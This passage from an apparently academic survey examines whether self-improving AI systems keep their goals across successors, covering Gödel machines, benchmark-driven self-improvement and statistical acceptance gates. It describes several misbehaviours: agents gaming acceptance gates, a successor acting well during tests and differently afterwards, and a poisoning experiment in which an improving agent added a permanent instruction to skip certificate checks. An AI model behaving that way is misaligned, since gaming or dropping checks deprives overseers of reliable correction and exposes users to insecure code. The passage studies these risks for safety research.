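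The loss in the discounted total never exceeds 0.1, so it wouldn't worry people who cared only about that total. But designers often add discounting to make the calculations manageable, and still care about what the agent does later.

Mistakes in what the agent knows don't grow in this way. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.005 at each step can lose at most 0.1, and this limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1. The agent keeps optimising its slightly wrong goal well and has no reason to make that goal worse. This is only reassuring if the error is small in every situation. In the paper-clip example from Section 2, the written goal seemed nearly right until a powerful successor found cases where it was badly wrong.

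The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't model people who notice the decline and intervene. Still, the result weakens premise 5 of the argument in Section 2, that formal results will limit which successors a predecessor approves. Even if a predecessor engineered a legible successor with exactly the right goal, the 2016 theorem would not guarantee that the successor kept acting well by that goal if it optimised imperfectly and could edit itself.

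### Agents that cannot work everything out

Theorem 3 also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that its agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real agent might know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016, drops this assumption. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market. It keeps revising the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against them.

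This fits awkwardly with UDT, which relies on what the agent believed before its observations. A logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to think, so commitments based on them would be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use later conclusions whenever that helps it. They give an example in which UDT 1.1 already does this with ordinary evidence.

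In the example, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after those particular flips, UDT 1.1 pays when it estimates the chance of heads at less than 10/11, the point where a $10 loss on heads cancels a $100 gain on tails. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores the flips it did see and always pays, as it would with a fair coin. It therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. Nobody has yet worked out how to get the same behaviour when the agent learns something by thinking, partly because it is unclear what would count as an observation.

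One tiling result applies to logical inductors that do not use UDT. In the long run, such an agent learns not to expect any gain from handing its next few decisions to another program. But the other program has to choose its actions without looking at the world and be simple enough for the agent to work out all those actions in advance. The result also covers only a fixed number of steps, and small doubts about each step add up over longer periods.

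Lack of experience is another obstacle. A logical inductor learns to predict the results of actions it often takes, but its estimates for actions it never takes can remain badly wrong. Rewriting its own code is usually an action it has never taken.

### An attempt to remove omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned manuscript online by June 2026, claims to remove the omniscience assumption from Theorem 3. It names no journal or conference, so its theorems are best treated as unverified claims.

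Its starting point seems sound. Suppose Faith in Joint Argmax fails by a small amount, because the scheduler expects 89 parcels from its later choice instead of 90. The error passes through the rest of the proof without growing, so the scheduler prefers an edit by at most one parcel. Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also add to the total rather than multiply it. This makes the distinction between engineered and trained successors less sharp. A predecessor that was almost certain how a trained successor chose would almost satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it would need a way to show that its remaining doubt was small.

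The manuscript then lets the agent learn from the rewards it receives, and argues that the average error shrinks to zero over time. An agent can meet this condition and still never stop making mistakes. If it wrongly prefers an edit in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will have made 100 mistakes after 10,000 rounds (1 per cent of rounds) and 1,000 after a million (0.1 per cent). If one of those edits hands control to a different successor, the agent may have no later rounds in which to do better.

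The guarantee also depends on one of three conditions:

- What the agent does in one situation gives no information about what it does in another.
- The agent's preferred action is the best one whatever it does in the other situation. The agent can check this for itself, but it may miss the best policy overall.
- The agent commits itself to trying every combination of ordinary actions again and again, though less and less often.

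The third route doesn't require the agent to make irreversible edits, because the agent can try the equivalent actions without an edit. But an agent that makes only one decision can't use this route. A predecessor that can replace itself only once has much the same limitation, unless it can practise on equivalent choices first.

### Successors that are better at thinking

None of these results covers a successor that reasons better than its predecessor. In Theorem 3, the later self may have seen more, but it uses the same prior and rule, and it has nothing further to work out because its predecessor was omniscient. Everitt and colleagues start with an agent that already acts optimally. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, the first agent is within a small margin of the best possible, so no successor could be better by more than that margin. The result for logical inductors compares the agent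 only with programs simple enough for the agent to predict.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* keeps the restriction to one changed choice and requires both versions of the agent to share a single logical inductor. It lists the case of a successor with its own inductor as an open question, because the two systems might disagree about the probability of almost anything. The predecessor would need a reason to accept the successor's probabilities over its own.

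Communication between predecessor and successor might help. In notes on GitHub (abramdemski, 2025), Demski describes working on a follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust", based on Garrabrant's idea that UDT agents could send each other messages. His first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several later drafts. The manuscript on omniscience suggests that a predecessor could use such a message to tell its successor which questions matter for its decisions and how accurately it must learn the answers, without trying to predict what the successor will do.

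Proof-based agents have an advantage here. Payor's program in Section 6 can accept a successor that searches for proofs far more cleverly than it does, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who finds it. But if an expected-utility agent gives a plan a 40 per cent chance of success and its more capable successor gives it 90 per cent, the agent can't determine whose estimate is better by checking the successor's working line by line. It needs other evidence that the successor's estimates are good.

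## Whether an AI designer would approve its successor by proof or by test

A predecessor could decide whether to accept a more capable successor by testing it on problems with known answers, or by requiring a proof before building it. The choice matters for tiling theory because a predecessor can rely on a theorem only if it checks the theorem's assumptions. If it just runs a benchmark and keeps the higher-scoring version, it can't use the results in Sections 6 and 7 to conclude that this version will keep its goal.

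### Rewriting only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world, such as a learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms about its hardware, its own starting code, the possible behaviour of its environment and the cost of computation. A further axiom states its utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher tries out replacement programs until it can prove this about one of them:

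> Switching to this replacement now has higher utility than leaving the present code as it is.

The machine then runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so it has to compare a rewrite with what it might find later. Suppose the delivery scheduler is a Gödel machine that delivers 90 parcels a day on time. It finds a rewrite that would raise this to 92 but delete the proof searcher. If it waited a week, it would find one that raises it to 95. Over a year, switching now gives 365 × 92 = 33,580 parcels on time, and waiting gives 7 × 90 + 358 × 95 = 34,640. The statement that switching now is better than continuing to search is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and keeps searching. For this reason Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal, given its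 utility function and axioms.

The proof must also account for any rewrites the replacement will make, because they affect the replacement's utility. Such assurance about a line of successors would be useful to a predecessor, but the Löbian obstacle from Section 6 would return if the replacement also acted on proofs.

Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either utility. But the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is worthwhile, however large.

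### Rewriting on benchmark scores

Requiring proof that a change will help would exclude nearly every change to present-day AI agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes code. The tool seems bound to help, but it may confuse the agent if its designer tuned it for a different kind of project. Nobody can prove in advance which will happen, so the paper's system tries each change and measures the result.

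The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Like AlphaEvolve in Section 5, it keeps a collection of programs, but here the programs are versions of the agent itself. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the collection, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
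2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the collection, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The changes also helped when the agents used a different language model, Claude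 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 per cent.

When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at coding. The best agent's line of descent included two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only agents that outscored their parents would have rejected both.

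But the benchmark measures only coding. If the delivery scheduler improved itself this way and the benchmark counted only late parcels, a child that lost the night curfew would score at least as well as one that kept it. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the process could amplify misalignment over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in sealed environments with time limits.

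### Statistical guarantees

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations. Some of these approximations have their own guarantees.

They are needed because a worse version can score better by luck, and a system that judges many versions will eventually accept a lucky one. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a program that adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight examples, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement.

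Their own gate limits the chance that this ever happens, however long the system runs. The designer chooses a total risk, δ, and divides it among the tests. One valid rule lets the k-th test wrongly accept a change with probability at most

> δ / (k(k + 1))

If δ is 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. These shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, even over infinitely many tests.

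The price is a large amount of testing. Suppose a change improves the average score by μ, the permitted risk of wrongly accepting a change is α, and the designer accepts a chance β of missing a real improvement. For a simple version of the test, it is enough to compare the old and new systems on more than

> (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm. With δ at 5 per cent and β at 10 per cent, this gives:

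| True improvement | Examples for the first test | Examples for the tenth test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 2,400 | 3,700 |
| 1 percentage point | 236,000 | 368,000 |

Better-designed tests need fewer examples, but confirming a small improvement always takes many. An AI designer could combine several small changes and test them together, as Christiano suggested for other reasons (Section 4).

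The guarantee covers only the average score on tasks from one declared source, and only for the object that the designer tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish a finished network from the procedure that trained it. Confirming that one successor is better doesn't confirm that the next network from the same procedure will be. The guarantee also doesn't cover how often improvements will turn up, and a designer could satisfy the gate by rejecting every candidate.

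In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) consider it too strict to limit the chance of any mistake, because the gate then rejects many useful changes. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by more than a chosen tolerance. They compared it with a greedy gate, which accepts any higher score, on question-answering and programming tasks. On average, 45.59 per cent of the updates that the greedy gate accepted made the system worse, compared with 2.78 per cent for TRUST. TRUST also led to higher final scores than other statistical gates. Its guarantee holds only if reusing the same test examples inflates a system's scores by no more than the designer allowed for.

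Limiting the share of mistakes works well when changes differ only in how much they help. If TRUST accepts 100 updates under a 5 per cent limit, about five of them may be bad. That tradeoff is good if each bad update only slightly lowers performance, but terrible if one of them removes a safeguard.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study whether an agent that keeps changing itself will still be able to learn. Their agent makes a change only when it can prove an immediate gain in utility, but it measures utility on limited evidence, so a change can be harmful even when the proof is correct. Suppose the agent must classify points on a line from ten examples, each labelled yes or no. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any pattern of ten labels, so switching to such polynomials gives a provable gain in fit. But because they can match any pattern,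 a perfect fit is no evidence about the eleventh point.

An agent that modifies itself can provably still learn reliably if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models its changes could lead to. Capacity measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. The Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it improves the score on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error. The result assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, but a successor that acts in the world would probably change the situations it later meets.

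| Gate | Guarantee | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Each rewrite is better than waiting for another | The utility function in its axioms |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None beyond the observed scores | A coding benchmark |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A small chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement | Average score on declared tasks |
| TRUST | A small expected share of accepted updates that lose more than a set amount | Average score on declared tasks |
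| Two-Gate rule | Each accepted change probably reduces the true error | Error on data from one fixed source |

Someone has to choose the quantity in the last column before any of these gates can work. The gates protect a predecessor's goal only if that quantity is the goal or closely tracks it.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Even with exactly the right quantity, no automatic gate can be perfect. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this for gates that always reach a decision. A gate is sound if it never accepts a program that is no improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Suppose a program's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs the number 1, and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the present agent scores 0. Now consider a candidate, q, that works like this:

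1. It runs the gate on the question of whether q should replace the present agent.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain a description of itself, so it is possible to write q. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate isn't complete.

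Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do. But they also rule out several ways around the result. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals fails in the same way, because the list can contain a program like q. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but some program still defeats the gate. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that asks a person.

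Nobody is likely to submit q itself, but a milder version of the problem is realistic. An AI that proposes changes and sees which ones pass the gate can learn to predict what will pass. It could then propose changes that pass without doing what the designer wants.

Designers can recover both soundness and completeness by testing for a limited time. The gate runs each program in a finite list of proposals for, say, a million steps, and picks one that scores better than the present agent within that time. The trick with q now fails because q would have to run the gate to carry out its plan. The gate runs several programs for up to a million steps each, so q runs out of time and scores 0. But the gate is sound and complete only for the score within the time limit.

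This leaves room for a different failure. Suppose there are six tasks and the gate allows one minute for each. The first agent solves all six but takes two minutes on each. Each successor solves one more task within the time limit than its predecessor did, but one fewer in total.

| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
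| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every step because the measured score rises, even though the true score falls by half. This happens without any agent trying to deceive anyone. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a real system in which the scores used to decide acceptance could rise while correctness by an outside measure fell.

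Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss in this example. But a predecessor whose goal concerns the next twenty years can't wait that long for a test result before it approves a successor.

### Building only what one can verify

An AI designer can write a successor and a proof together and reject anything it can't prove, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. Moser and colleagues agree that this rule can be sound. It will miss infinitely many real improvements, but this could matter very little if the improvements it can prove are good enough. Schmidhuber made a similar argument in response to Rice's theorem, noting that the theorem concerns infinite ranges of possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. He admitted that people usually can't tell in advance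 whether a given program has a provable improvement.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) also allows that someone might prove that a particular agent always follows certain rules. Such a proof is easy for an agent that never does anything. For a useful agent, the designer would need a new proof after every change to the code. If the agent learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might learn from any possible history.

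Jilk therefore discusses a separate program, a governor, that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks the forbidden ones. The designer would only have to prove that the governor works, and the agent could learn freely. For example, the delivery scheduler's governor could block any command to send out a van after ten at night. A trained network could plan the routes, and the proof would still hold after any amount of retraining.

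This becomes harder when the agent can build successors. As with the verified systems in Section 2, the rules would have to cover its successors too, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary successor would break them. The designer could instead require every successor to have the same governor. Jilk notes that a successor would then need the same inputs and outputs as its predecessor, with the same meanings. If the governor checks only commands to vans, a successor with delivery drones could fly them all night unchecked. It is also unclear whether a governor could always recognise whether it had been installed correctly in another system.

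Unlike the curfew, which is a rule about the scheduler's own commands, "no parcel arrives late" is a claim about the world, so proving it requires assumptions about roads, weather and customers. A Gödel machine can include such assumptions among its axioms, even as probabilities, but stating an assumption precisely doesn't make it true. If the axioms leave out strikes, the machine might prove that it should send every parcel through a single depot. The proof would be valid, but a strike at that depot would stop every delivery.

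Jilk distinguishes verification, which shows that an agent follows its rules, from validation, which shows that the rules lead to good outcomes, and argues that attempts to validate outcomes in the physical world are futile. The argument is right about certainty, its main target, but a company can still learn a great deal about next winter's deliveries from last winter's. According to Moser and colleagues, exact evaluation would need finitely many actions and observations, a fixed end point, a limit on the agent's computing at each step, and an environment whose probabilities and rewards a program can calculate exactly. These conditions can hold in a board game but not in a delivery company's work.

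The reply works well for rules about a program's own behaviour and for goals in artificial worlds. For a goal about the outside world, the designer can prove only that the goal will be met if certain assumptions hold, and it has to test those assumptions.

### Proofs that AI systems write

In 2016 Jilk expected the burden of proof to remain very high unless someone found a breakthrough in proving theorems about software. AI systems may now be providing one. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goedel-Architect, an AI system that writes such proofs, has solved 99.2 per cent of a standard test set of competition problems. Moser and colleagues published Lean proofs of their main theorems with their paper.

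If proofs become easy to produce, an AI designer could demand them far more often than a human company would, even from a successor much more capable than itself. This is the best reason to expect approval to require formal proof. The competition problems are a favorable test, though, because each is a short, exact statement that a person has already written. Nobody has a statement like that for "this successor will pursue my goal".

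Li and colleagues built an agent that writes Lean proofs and rewrites its own instructions, tools and working procedure. The first version made one attempt at a proof and checked it once. Over 15 generations of rewriting, the practice problems became harder as the agents improved. On 244 problems not used in this process, the first agent solved 12.7 per cent and the best later one 45.1 per cent. With a fixed set of practice problems, the best agent reached only 32.0 per cent.

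Lean checks whether each theorem has been proved, but it doesn't evaluate the rewrites. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system chooses parents for the next generation largely by how many problems they solve. One ninth-generation agent solved 11.9 per cent of the separate problems, fewer than the original agent. So even though the agents write proofs and Lean can check them, the researchers select new versions of the agents by testing. Proving that new instructions make a language model better at mathematics would be much harder than proving the theorems.

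The researchers also had to protect Lean from the agents. Their software rejects answers that contain either commands that could replace the theorem or placeholders that make Lean accept a step without proof. It also runs the agents' code separately from the proof checker. A predecessor that required a proof before approving its successor would need similar precautions, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would not justify approval.

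### An instruction to skip a security check

Testing doesn't require an exact statement of the goal, and it can reveal false assumptions about the world. But a self-improving system can pass on to its successors any faults that the tests miss.

Roesner and Kohno studied such a case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). They experimented on Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which one agent does the tasks and another improves both the first agent's instructions and its own. When a program connects to a secure website, it normally checks a certificate that shows who runs the site. Roesner and Kohno added benchmark tasks involving sites that had issued their own certificates, which normally fail this check. The improving agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check.

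Pu and colleagues report that later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks unrelated to the poisoned ones. This continued after the researchers let the system evolve further on a clean benchmark. That would make sense if no task on the clean benchmark penalised insecure code, since removing the instruction would not then have improved the system's score.

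The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken changes. It shows what one capable model did under a deliberate attack, but not how often safeguards would disappear without an attack. While setting up the experiment, the researchers also had to deal with an accidental leak of an answer key in Hyperagents.

A proof gate could have caught the lost check if its specification had required every secure connection to verify the certificate. A single test that the code refuses a bad certificate could have caught it too. The safeguard was lost because the gate didn't cover it, and a proof gate would have let the same change through if its specification had also omitted the check.

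Designers could look for unexpected changes instead of listing every safeguard in advance. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index, which compares a system's answers over repeated rounds of improvement. They set the weights of its parts, and the level at which the system should stop, using 18 practice tasks:

| Part of the index | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the answers | 0.38 |
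| Statistical pattern of the answers | 0.29 |
| Format and organisation | 0.21 |
| Choice of words | 0.12 |

On 189 further tasks, a model with 8 billion weights improved its scores by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36, well below the stopping level of 0.44. But on the truthfulness tasks the model broke the researchers' rules 170 times, and in 91 of these cases it made something up. Separate checks caught these violations, which the researchers could easily have missed if they had looked only at the average index.

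Despite its name, the index measures changes in answers, not in goals. A system could adopt a new goal and keep giving the same answers until it had a reason to act differently. If each part runs from 0 to 1 and the index is their weighted sum, a complete change of meaning alone would score only 0.38. The paper's results also need an independent check, because it gives the share of tasks that settled within the limit as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

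### A correct program with the wrong goal

A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification captures the goal. Suppose the scheduler's specification says that a scanner must record every parcel before its promised time, and the designer has proved that the program meets it. The program could have drivers scan all their parcels as they leave the depot. The proof would be correct and every record would be on time, even though customers were still waiting for their parcels.

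| Error | Would a proof catch it? | Would tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks its specification in a very rare case | Yes | Only if a test includes that case |
| The designer's assumptions about traffic are false | No | Often, in trials on real roads |
| The specification leaves out the curfew | No | Only if someone checks for night driving |
| The specification counts scans, not deliveries | No | Only if someone asks the customers |

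Tests would do no better than a proof on the last row if the testers also looked only at the scanner records. They have an advantage when the tester can recognise a bad result without having described it beforehand. A predecessor that can't read its goal from its own weights might be able to do this. Salib's AI1, from Section 2, couldn't write down whether it valued paper clips or the bending of metal, but it might react differently to watching AI2 cast clips than to watching it bend metal. It could then reject AI2 without stating its goal. This would work only if AI2 behaved the same way during the tests as afterwards. A successor that knew what AI1 liked to see could bend metal during the tests and cast clips later.

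A sensible designer would therefore use both methods. It could use proofs for the parts that have short, exact specifications, such as a governor or the gate itself, and tests for everything that depends on the world or on a judgement it can't put into words.

The gate may be the most important of these parts for tiling theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that selects parents. Li and colleagues keep Lean out of their agents' reach, and Wu and colleagues place their gate in a protected layer that no accepted change may rewrite. In each case, people decided that the gate should stay. An AI system that designs its whole successor could leave the gate out, and a certificate from the old gate wouldn't cover that decision, because the certificate concerns only scores under the existing rules.

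Suppose a predecessor runs 236,000 comparisons to confirm each improvement of one percentage point. A successor that is confident in its own designs might consider this a waste and drop the tests, just as the scheduler dropped its curfew in Section 1. Whether it would drop them is a tiling question because it depends on the successor's motives. The question arises even if no system in the line ever proves anything about another, and a record of good approval decisions doesn't answer it.
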